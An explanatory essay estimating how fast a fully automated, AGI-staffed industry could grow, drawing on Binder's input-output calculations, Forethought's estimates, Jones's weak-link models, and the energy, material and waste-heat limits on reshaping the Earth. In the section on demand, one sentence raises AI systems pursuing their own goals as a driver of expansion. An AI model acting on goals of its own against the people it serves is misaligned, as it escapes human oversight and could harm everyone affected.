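Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks this is why people reinvest so little of what they make. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder writes that Americans consume about four-fifths of their output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If Americans built many more factories, they would have nobody to staff them.

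That would change if machines could do the machinist's job. Factories already make the metal, motors, batteries and electronics that go into a robot, so industry could produce workers as well as lathes. Binder assumes this becomes possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Today's systems fall short, especially in physical work. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s.

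Land once limited production as labour does now, because it supplied food, fodder for horses and most fuel. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a model in which much of the Industrial Revolution's growth came from a declining need for land. Population, wages and machinery all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarce and expensive, yet rents stayed almost flat. Coal and steam are the obvious explanation. An economy has therefore escaped such a constraint before, though it took many decades.

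### The Von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes in making more. The fastest steady rate is now called the Von Neumann growth rate. An economy with only two products, machines and energy, is enough to show the method. Suppose that expanding production takes these amounts:

| Input | To add 1 unit a year of machine output | To add 1 unit a year of energy output |
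|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Energy | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each number is an amount divided by an amount per year, so it is measured in years. The 0.5 means that building new capacity for making machines requires as many machines as that capacity will produce in half a year.

Let the economy make M machines and E units of energy a year, with both growing at the rate g. All output goes into expansion, so

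M = g × (0.5M + 0.4E)

E = g × (0.2M + 0.3E)

Dividing by g shows that the table of numbers turns the mix of M and E into the same mix multiplied by 1/g. Mathematicians call such a multiplier an eigenvalue of the table, or matrix. If λ stands for it, it has to satisfy

(0.5 − λ)(0.3 − λ) − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0

The solutions are 0.7 and 0.1. The smaller one would require a negative quantity of machines or energy, which leaves 0.7. Therefore

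g = 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 a year

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ g ≈ 0.69 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.49 years

The economy doubles about every six months, provided it makes two machines for every unit of energy. If it makes 200 machines and 100 units of energy a year, it has to add capacity for 286 machines and 143 units of energy a year to grow at this rate. Building that capacity takes its entire output, about 200 machines (0.5 × 286 + 0.4 × 143) and 100 units of energy (0.2 × 286 + 0.3 × 143).

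In this calculation, the growth rate depends only on how much equipment and energy it takes to make more equipment and energy, not on new ideas. If production also needed human workers, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which the workforce grew, however little equipment and energy production required.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of forum posts from 2026, Binder does this calculation for 398 industries. He uses the US government's 2017 tables of what each industry buys from every other industry, along with government records of the equipment and buildings each one holds. Unlike the two-product example, his calculation includes the materials that production uses up and the replacement of worn-out equipment.

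The economist Wassily Leontief developed tables of this kind in the 1930s. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but the American economy of 1950 looked much like that of 1945. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and nobody has tested the tables against a change that large.

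Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Every job also needs computing power. Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would plausibly match a human brain. On that estimate, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers.

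The table adds his assumptions one at a time. "Around the clock" allows for realistic maintenance and cooling.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year, around the clock | Doubling time, around the clock | Doubling time, at today's operating hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computers replace labour at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
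| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |

The cost of robots and computers has little effect on the doubling time. Multiplying both costs by ten lengthens the doubling time in the second row from 0.9 to 1.5 years, with plants running around the clock. The effect is small because robot factories and data centres make up only about 2% of the fastest-growing economy at the central prices, while construction, machinery and metals make up over 40%.

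Poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, mainly because iron is plentiful. Oil is a bigger problem. Running everything on solar power and batteries would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, though industry would still double in about a year and a half.

Delays cost more the faster an economy grows, because everything tied up in a half-finished factory could have been making something else. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works through an economy with a single product, where a is the growth rate without delays and τ is the delay in years:

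g = a × e^(−gτ)

With the earlier rate of 1.43 and a delay of six months, growth falls to 0.91 a year, and the doubling time rises from about six months to nine. If engineers then made every machine twice as productive, doubling *a*, growth would rise only 56%, to 1.41. To double the growth rate, they would also have to halve the delay.

The last row of the table assumes that people reinvest a little over half of what the economy makes. This is the least certain step because it depends on what people want, which can't be inferred from data on industrial purchases. The share might be far higher if a government were preparing for war, or far lower if voters wanted bigger houses.

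### The first few years

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if it already makes the right mix of products. Suppose the two-product economy starts out making 100 machines and 100 units of energy a year, which is too few machines relative to energy. If it uses every new machine to make more machines, machine output doubles in about four months, but energy output doesn't grow during that time. Both can grow together only once the economy makes 200 machines a year, so energy output takes ten months to double for the first time instead of six.

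The United States is in a similar position, because it makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the fastest route from today's economy to the fastest-growing one, without letting anyone's consumption fall. In his model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors to double, because power stations take a lot of equipment and the country already produces so much energy that doubling it requires a large addition.

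| Energy output | Today's operating hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times ignore delays. If new capacity takes half a year to come into use and at most half of output goes into investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with round-the-clock operation, and the second takes another 2.3 years. The number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million by about the fourth year. Tearing down existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, since most are homes, shops and hospitals that people still use.

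This model counts time from full automation and assumes a planner who directs investment perfectly. Real investors would hesitate, but that may slow growth less than one would expect. In a simpler model, Binder supposes that investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector that then grows by itself. If they invest 13%, about the share Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years, and if they invest 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output. This holds only if the small automated sector can make or buy everything it needs from the start, which is doubtful for something like a chip plant.

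### Older ways of making things

In the first two parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that robots would work with the methods of 2017. Part 3 drops this assumption, and Binder finds that if labour had been free, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017.

The reason is that engineers spent those seventy years trying to save labour. Binder compares a steel mill from 1947 that employs fifty people with a modern one that employs five but needs far more machinery for each ton of steel. The modern mill is better when workers are expensive, but the old one is better when robots are cheap and machinery is scarce. Binder had a computer choose the cheapest method for each of 97 products from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He also removed things that factories need only because people work there, such as offices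 and driver's cabs.

Binder's central estimate is then a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The higher figures are weak because they depend partly on how cheaply engineers could build equipment that only has to last a few years, and for this Binder used estimates from the AI model Claude, not measurements. Comparing goods from 1947 with goods from 2017 is also difficult, so he could include only 97 of the 398 industries.

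History suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main reason industry expands slowly. Engineers learned an enormous amount between 1947 and 2017, yet American industry became slower at reproducing itself because they were not trying to make it reproduce faster.

### People directed by AI

Robots might not be the first source of faster physical growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins with a stage in which AI systems direct human workers. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone, for example, while an AI system gives advice on each step. Forethought estimates the gain as follows:

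| Source of gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times |
| Office workers moving to manual jobs | About 2 times |
| Combined | About 10 times |

The evidence for the first two rows is that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms about three times as much. But a firm may do well because of its location or its prices, which other firms can't copy by following advice. In Part 3 of his series, Binder cites research in which management, research, information technology and education together explained only about a third of the productivity gap between American factories.

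The estimate also barely accounts for equipment. Twice as many people working twice as well would soon need more trucks and lathes, and running existing plants for longer hours could probably raise output to two or three times today's level at most. A tenfold gain therefore looks too high while machinery is still scarce, though even a doubling would help build the first robot factories.

In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses the fact that American manufacturers in 2022 produced about half the value of their physical capital, so that capital would take about two years to reproduce itself. Better management by AI might cut this to one year. The second assumes a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen this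 to a year or two, but savings on human engineers and managers would bring it back to about a year.

This agrees with Binder, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method and gives the second method less weight.

Unlike Binder in the first two parts, Forethought also expects growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve with every few doublings of cumulative production. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. The last stage Forethought describes, in which machines shrink to the scale of atoms, depends on much more speculative technology.

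### Chips

Advanced computer chips are among the hardest things to make, so they could delay everything that depends on them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. A new chip plant takes a long time to start working well, and a wafer of advanced chips takes about 90 days to make.

Binder, who posts on LessWrong as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that building more chip plants can compensate for long lead times. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail and that a problem could be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. This is a real weakness, because the tables measure inputs by cost, and an inexpensive input can still stop production if nobody can replace it.

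How much this matters depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. By Binder's central estimate, replacing an American workforce of about 165 million people would take about 1.3 million servers with eight chips each, or about ten million chips. Manufacturers already make millions of AI chips. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude. If a robot worker needs a hundred times more computing than Binder's central estimate, the same workforce would require a billion chips, and chip production might well limit growth for years. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher would slow growth considerably, though he expects those costs to fall quickly.

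### Tasks that machines cannot do

The economist Charles Jones thinks a few tasks that are hard to automate, which he calls weak links, could hold back everything else. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models these weak links across the whole economy, much as Benjamin Jones did for research.

If machines can do a share s of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and nothing changes in the others, output is multiplied by

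(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives Jones's value for σ as 0.2. That produces these results:

| Share of tasks with unlimited output | Total output compared with today |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times |
| 90% | 1.78 times |
| 99% | 3.16 times |
| 100% | No limit |

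The second row matches an estimate by Jones, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He estimates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he assumes is half of all economic inputs. He points out that computing power has become about 100 million times more plentiful since the early 1970s, while American incomes have kept growing at 2% a year, as they have since 1870. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only when machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that are weak links.

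Binder replies that workers can move to the tasks machines can't yet do. If machines do 19 tasks out of 20, everyone who worked on those 19 can help with the last one. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short again. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and Binder thinks AI systems would probably have learned the last task by then. The formula above leaves out this movement of workers. If freed workers could double the amount done of every remaining task in the 50% case, output would rise to about 2.4 times its original level instead of 1.19 times. That estimate is too high because some tasks also need equipment, such as cranes, that retrained workers can't replace.

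Moving also fails if the last task takes a skill that few people have. But automated industry only needs machines that can mine, build, machine parts and assemble. It can grow just as fast if people still do jobs such as babysitting and singing.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two possibilities for how long the weak links will last. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. In an earlier draft, they also considered a world in which people always keep a few tasks, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people themselves improve.

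These dates are uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's answers to measure how many tasks machines had taken over in the past, and extrapolated from a period when each new machine could do only a few kinds of work. Bayesian Investor objects that weak links stop mattering once AI is general enough to do them too. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Binder and Jones and Tonetti could both be right, since Binder asks what would happen after industry is fully automated, while Jones and Tonetti ask when that would be.

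### Who would want so much

Factories expand only if someone wants what they make. People might decide they have enough, and growth would then slow even if industry could double every year.

Binder thinks there is a lot of unmet demand, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, so this demand could run out within a decade of full automation. After that, growth would depend on other motives, such as rivalry between countries. Binder imagines two equal countries that could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years and could use that output to make weapons.

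That is a plausible reason for some governments to keep building, but a treaty or a lack of enemies could remove it. Demand could also come from someone who wanted to remake a continent, or from AI systems that pursued their own goals.

### What economists expect

Most economists forecast far smaller effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main estimates. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points. Binder objects that such forecasts avoid the question, because Acemoglu in effect assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years.

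That complaint does not apply to the next question, in which Karger and colleagues asked economists to suppose that AI makes rapid progress by 2030. This scenario includes robots that can do every task in an autonomous factory, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median economist still expected GDP to grow by only 3.5% a year in 2050, a rate that would double it in about 20 years. Their 80% range ran from 1.0% to 7.0%. AI experts were more optimistic, but their median was just 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

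Binder writes that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. The survey gives some reason to doubt this, because the economists were forecasting for a world with extremely capable robots. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different effects from capable AI, and less because they expected different rates of progress.

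However, survey respondents read that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. Many may have pictured robots that could run a factory but rarely did. Respondents also forecast GDP, while Binder estimates physical output. If machines made steel almost free, an economy could produce eight times as much steel with a much smaller rise in GDP. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between doubling in 20 years and doubling in one or two.

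The economists' reasons included slow adoption, shortages of chips and energy, the time it takes to build power stations, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. Binder's model already includes building times and, more roughly, energy and chips. The lack of precedent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no country has ever been able to manufacture workers. Slow adoption is the strongest objection, and Binder's model can't resolve it. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

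### Human-level ability would be enough

Binder's main calculation assumes AI systems that work about as well as people do and use the production methods of 2017, so it doesn't require superintelligence. If the model is right, human-level ability and automation are enough to make physical industry grow at least ten times as fast as it does now. The growth comes from having many more workers, and they need only ordinary ability.

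Whether intelligence is the binding constraint depends on which kind of intelligence is meant. If manufacturers could build millions of machines with ordinary human abilities, those machines could staff far more factories than a few thousand extra geniuses could. Labour would then no longer be scarce, and the binding constraints would be equipment, energy and construction time. A superintelligence could ease these by designing simpler machines or quicker ways to build, but growth would already be fast without it.

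Abundant machinery would speed up only some of the changes someone might want to make to the Earth. Ten doublings would provide about a thousand times as many excavators, if there were enough energy and materials to build and run them. They could clear a forest very quickly, but oaks planted in its place would grow no faster than they do now.

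## The energy, materials and time needed to remake the Earth's surface

Building more excavators takes metal, and running them takes energy. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy demand at 633 exajoules (billion billion joules) a year, an average of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Better reasoning can find cheaper ways to collect energy and better uses for it. But under the known laws of physics, nobody can create energy, turn iron ore into iron without a minimum amount of energy, or use energy without giving off heat.

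### Energy payback time

It takes energy to build a power source. Its energy payback time is how long it needs to deliver as much energy as its builders spent on it. A solar panel that takes 60 units of energy to make and yields 2 units a day has a payback time of 30 days. If the owners spend all the energy from their panels on making more panels, the fastest possible growth rate is

growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

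In this example, the rate is 1/30 a day, so the number of panels doubles every 21 days (0.69 × 30). That is less than the payback time because each new panel immediately starts helping to make more. Growth can't be faster than this even if labour, factories and materials cost nothing.

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, published in June 2026, Binder calculates this limit for the American economy, assuming that robots do all the work. If present-day solar farms supplied all the energy, they would take about 1.6 years to generate as much as was used throughout the supply chain to build them. The whole economy could then double every 1.4 years at best. With today's mix of fuels it could double in about seven months, but Binder rejects fossil fuels for long-term growth because of the carbon dioxide they would release, and nuclear power because large plants take too long to build.

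### The least energy that materials need

Iron ore is mostly iron and oxygen bound together, and separating them takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the method. Chemists can calculate this minimum, called the Gibbs free energy, for any material. Binder compares it with the energy manufacturers use now, in megajoules (million joules) per kilogram.

| Material | Energy used today | Thermodynamic minimum |
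|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Aluminium oxide film, to keep out moisture | 200 | 0.02 |

The middle column somewhat overstates the waste because it includes the fuel that power stations burn to make electricity. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Even a perfect metallurgist could therefore do little more than halve the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel.

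The film leaves much more room for improvement, because nearly all of the energy goes into laying it down evenly. For copper, the theoretical minimum energy is below zero, because the sulphur in its ore releases energy when it combines with oxygen. But miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and grinding the rock takes far more energy than the chemistry.

### A power supply that could double in 16 days

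Engineers can also save energy by using less material. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. If the number of panels doubles every few weeks, each one has to last only long enough to help make more panels. Binder therefore designs every part of his system for one year of use.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would roll the film out on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. Batteries made of iron ore would store energy for the night, and aluminium cables would carry electricity 1,000 kilometres.

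At a sunny site, each square metre receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. The panel converts a quarter of this to electricity, and dust, heat and wiring losses take a fifth of that, which leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre of panel takes about 4.1 megajoules, which the panel would generate in a little over a day. With batteries, converters and power lines included, the system would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it. If manufacturers could make every material with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, this would fall to 3.4 days.

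A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in about seven days if its factories cost nothing. In reality, the factories take energy to build, and this matters more in a fast-growing industry because a factory that is only a few weeks old has made few panels. Binder's estimates for 36 manufacturing steps lead to

growth rate × (10.4 + 154 × growth rate) = 1

with the growth rate measured per day. The 154 represents the energy in the factories. The solution is 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as present-day ones do, the system would take 32 days to double, even before these delays.

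A design like this shows that intelligence could achieve a lot before its contribution levels off. Cutting the payback time from a year to ten days is a 35-fold improvement, mostly from better design. Perfect manufacturing would then shorten the payback time by only another factor of three.

### Whether the rest of industry could keep up

Nobody has built this system. Binder designed it with the help of Claude and warns against taking the exact figures too seriously. He thinks the estimate that it would generate the energy used to make it in around ten days is fairly robust, because that energy is spread over many parts. Manufacturers do not yet make the two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale. Researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year.

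The 16-day limit also applies only to the power supply. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, but he thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might, since they need longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

His own tables for 2017 lend this some support. If energy were free, the American economy's doubling time would fall only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. An excellent solar panel would therefore speed up growth only a little unless engineers also redesigned the machines that make other machines.

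### Enough iron, but perhaps not enough copper

Binder adds up the materials his system would need at several sizes. The largest is 6 petawatts (6,000 terawatts), which would take panels on all of the world's land. Reserves are deposits that companies could profitably mine today, and resources also include deposits they might be able to mine later. All amounts are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | Needed for 18 terawatts | Needed for 1 petawatt | Needed for 6 petawatts | Reserves | Resources |
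|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | no estimate |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | no estimate |

Iodine and caesium would run short first, at around 100 terawatts. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium. Copper looks like a bigger problem than he suggests. By his figures, the known copper resources would be gone at about 1.7 petawatts, with panels covering less than a third of the land, though he writes that copper would run short only after they covered most of it.

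Geologists may find more copper, and aluminium can replace it in many cables and windings. The table gives little reason to expect a shortage of any material except caesium below a few hundred terawatts, but the design would have to change somewhere above 1 petawatt.

### From 18 terawatts to 6 petawatts

Eighteen terawatts is a little less than the world's present energy use. Six petawatts is about 333 times as much, or about 8.4 doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith report that energy use grew by 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024, a rate that doubles it about every 32 years.

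| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 8.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 32 years | Growth in energy use since 1964 | About 270 years |
| 1 year | Automated industry with present methods | Over 8 years |
| 5.5 months | Binder's 2017 tables, with free energy | Nearly 4 years |
| 32 days | Binder's solar system, with today's kind of factory | About 9 months |
| 16 days | Binder's solar system, with lighter factories and delays | About 134 days |

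The last four rows assume that an automated sector already supplies the first 18 terawatts. If it started with 18 gigawatts, a thousandth of that, it would first need ten more doublings, which would take 160 days at the fastest rate or ten years at one doubling a year.

In the final doubling, robots would have to cover half of the world's land with panels in 16 days, an area larger than India every day. Since the panels last only a year, the robots would then have to replace all of them annually, unless they switched to more durable ones.

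The six-petawatt estimate is also too high for Binder's panels. It assumes 40 watts from every square metre of land, including Antarctica, which gets far less sun than a desert. Better panels could make up part of the shortfall, but two-layer panels have a theoretical efficiency limit of about 46%, so they could not produce twice as much as Binder's.

Covering all the land with solar panels would leave no room for forests, farms or cities. Covering 5% of it would supply about 300 terawatts, 15 times today's energy use, and would still take 14 doublings, compared with 18 for all the land.

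### How deep the changes could go

The dry mass of all living things is about 1.1 trillion tonnes. If turning it into something else took 30 megajoules per kilogram, about what manufacturers now use to make polyethylene, the whole task would take 3.3 × 10²² joules. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, assumed about 100 megajoules per kilogram for machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves.

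*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* puts the chemical bond energy of rock at about 10 megajoules per kilogram and its density at about 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre. Chemically breaking down the top metre of all land, treated as solid rock, would therefore take about 4.5 × 10²⁴ joules.

Taking the whole planet apart means lifting all of its material out of its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density, this takes

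energy = (3/5) × G × M² ÷ R

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass and R is the radius. The Earth's mass of 6.0 × 10²⁴ kilograms and radius of 6,371 kilometres give about 2.2 × 10³² joules. The real figure is somewhat higher because the Earth is denser towards its centre.

| Task | At 18 terawatts | At 300 terawatts | At 6 petawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework all biomass at 30 megajoules per kilogram | 58 years | 3.5 years | 64 days |
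| Rework all biomass at 100 megajoules per kilogram | 194 years | 12 years | 7 months |
| Break down the top metre of rock on all land | 7,900 years | 470 years | 24 years |
| Take the Earth apart | 390 billion years | 24 billion years | 1.2 billion years |

These times assume that all the power goes into one task and none is wasted, so any real project would take longer. They also ignore limits other than energy, such as how fast plants grow. Land plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon and add roughly 60 billion tonnes a year. Replacing them with different plants would take at least seven or eight years even if none of the new growth died, and far longer for a mature forest.

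Destroying living things takes much less energy than remaking them into something chosen. In a mailing-list reply to Freitas, Peter McCluskey pointed out that machines could destroy life by cutting it into pieces and leave most of the chemical work for later. He imagined a machine that converts a tenth of the living matter it meets and stores the rest. At 30 megajoules per kilogram, that would cut the time in the first row of the table to about six years at 18 terawatts, less power than the world uses today.

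Moving soil also takes far fewer resources than changing it chemically. People move about 320 billion tonnes of rock and soil a year. At that rate, digging up the top metre of soil on all land would take about 700 years. With a thousand times as many machines, it would take less than a year.

The last row of the table assumes that people use only energy they can collect on land. The Sun's total output would supply enough energy to take the Earth apart in about a week. A reader of Forethought's newsletter mentions a 2013 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg to spend three decades dismantling Mercury and turning it into solar collectors in space. Dismantling Mercury would take less than a hundredth of the energy needed to dismantle the Earth, and each collector would help to power the next stage. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* notes that the machines would still need very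 large, hot radiators to get rid of waste heat.

Anyone relying on energy collected on the Earth could therefore reconfigure only the surface layer, which consists of plants, animals, soil, water, buildings and perhaps some metres of rock. That layer still includes nearly everything on the planet that people care about.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) estimated that all human technology in 1998 released about 0.02 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. People now use 20 terawatts, which is about 0.04 watts per square metre. That is still far less than the 3.1 watts per square metre of extra heating that people have caused through greenhouse gases and other changes to the atmosphere.

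Nuclear power on a much larger scale would change this, because it turns energy that would otherwise stay in atoms into heat. Fusion plants producing 6 petawatts would add about 12 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. At the same ratio, the fusion plants would warm it by about 9°C.

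Such a simple ratio becomes unreliable for large changes, but it gives an idea of the safe range. To keep the extra warming below 1°C, people would have to limit power from fusion and similar sources to about 700 terawatts, some 35 times today's energy use. They would reach that limit long before running out of fuel. By Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater, the oceans could supply 6 petawatts for more than 80 million years.

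Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate a more extreme limit, at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C. This would take about 22,000 times today's energy use. If energy use grew by 15% a year, it would reach that level in 67 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith get that date by applying a 15% growth rate to all energy use, so it is not a forecast. That is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, which was only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. But their limit is also too high, because their model ignores the greenhouse effect and so starts from about −18°C instead of the real average of about 15°C. Correcting this would roughly halve the limit. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before the surface reached 100°C.

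### Darker ground

Solar power has an advantage here, because sunlight warms the Earth whether or not anyone collects it. But panels are usually darker than the ground beneath them, so they absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected into space.

In *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, the climate researchers Lu and Smith describe the results of covering parts of the Sahara with panels in a computer model of the Earth's climate, oceans and vegetation.

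| Share of the Sahara covered | Warming in the desert | Warming worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5°C | 0.16°C |
| 50% | 2.5°C | 0.39°C |

With Binder's panels, 20% of the Sahara would supply about 74 terawatts, less than four times today's energy use. The warming can't simply be scaled up to all land, because forests are already much darker than desert sand. But if panels raised the share of sunlight that land absorbs by 15 percentage points, and 200 watts of sunlight reached each square metre, covering all land would add about 9 watts per square metre averaged over the whole planet. At the earlier ratio, that would cause roughly 6 to 7°C of warming.

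This limit is less rigid than the one for nuclear heat, because cleverer design would allow more solar power for the same amount of warming. Panels could reflect the wavelengths they can't use, or engineers could make other surfaces more reflective to compensate.

Rainfall may be harder to manage. In 2018, Li et al. found in another climate model that wind and solar farms across the Sahara would more than double local rainfall, especially in the Sahel, the dry region to the south. Darker ground heats the air above it, which rises and draws in moist air from the ocean. Plants then spread and darken the ground further.

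Lu and Smith's model also produced a wetter Sahara, but the Amazon lost about as much rain as the Sahara gained. *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover*, the study behind their article, reports damage to the Amazon forest and a northward spread of deciduous forests. The model leaves out Saharan dust, which carries nutrients to the Amazon, so Lu and Smith think the true effect could be larger.

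A planner might use this to turn the Sahara green. But if the model is right, anyone who also wanted to keep the Amazon unchanged would have to find another way to bring rain to one of the two regions. The goals for each region might be possible alone but not together, and a planner could discover this only by understanding the climate of the whole planet.

### Inventions within known physics

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that limits of this kind would make even a superintelligence's inventions look familiar. A superintelligence would have to get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, whose gravity drives the tides, and carry it as fuel or electricity, probably through networks much like today's grids and pipelines. They suspect that humans would have at least considered any energy source it built, even a working fusion plant.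 Their forecast came before three years of rapid progress in AI, but their argument about physics doesn't depend on the forecast.

They compare this with chess. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, but it rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries, and it still lost 24 of 1,200 games to another program, Stockfish. They also estimate, from ratings rather than actual games, that a grandmaster would reliably beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero started without its queen. Similarly, they expect that a superintelligence trying to make more paperclips would buy good equipment, choose cheap metal and build its factories near sources of energy. To develop fusion, it would run imperfect simulations and then choose experiments, as human physicists do.

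This is a good reason not to expect a machine to violate conservation of energy, but a much weaker reason to expect modest results. Binder's solar film relies on known physics and mostly on known materials, yet it could take about one thirty-fifth as long as today's panels to generate the energy used in making it. Large numbers of familiar machines could also change the Earth's surface enormously, as farmers have already shown with ploughs.

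The comparison with chess is also misleading because an industry that starts with too few machines can build more, whereas a player who starts without a queen can get one only by taking a pawn across the board. If the industry doubled in size every few months while its rivals took twenty years to double, it would make up a thousandfold disadvantage within a few years.

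## Self-copying machines at the scale of cells

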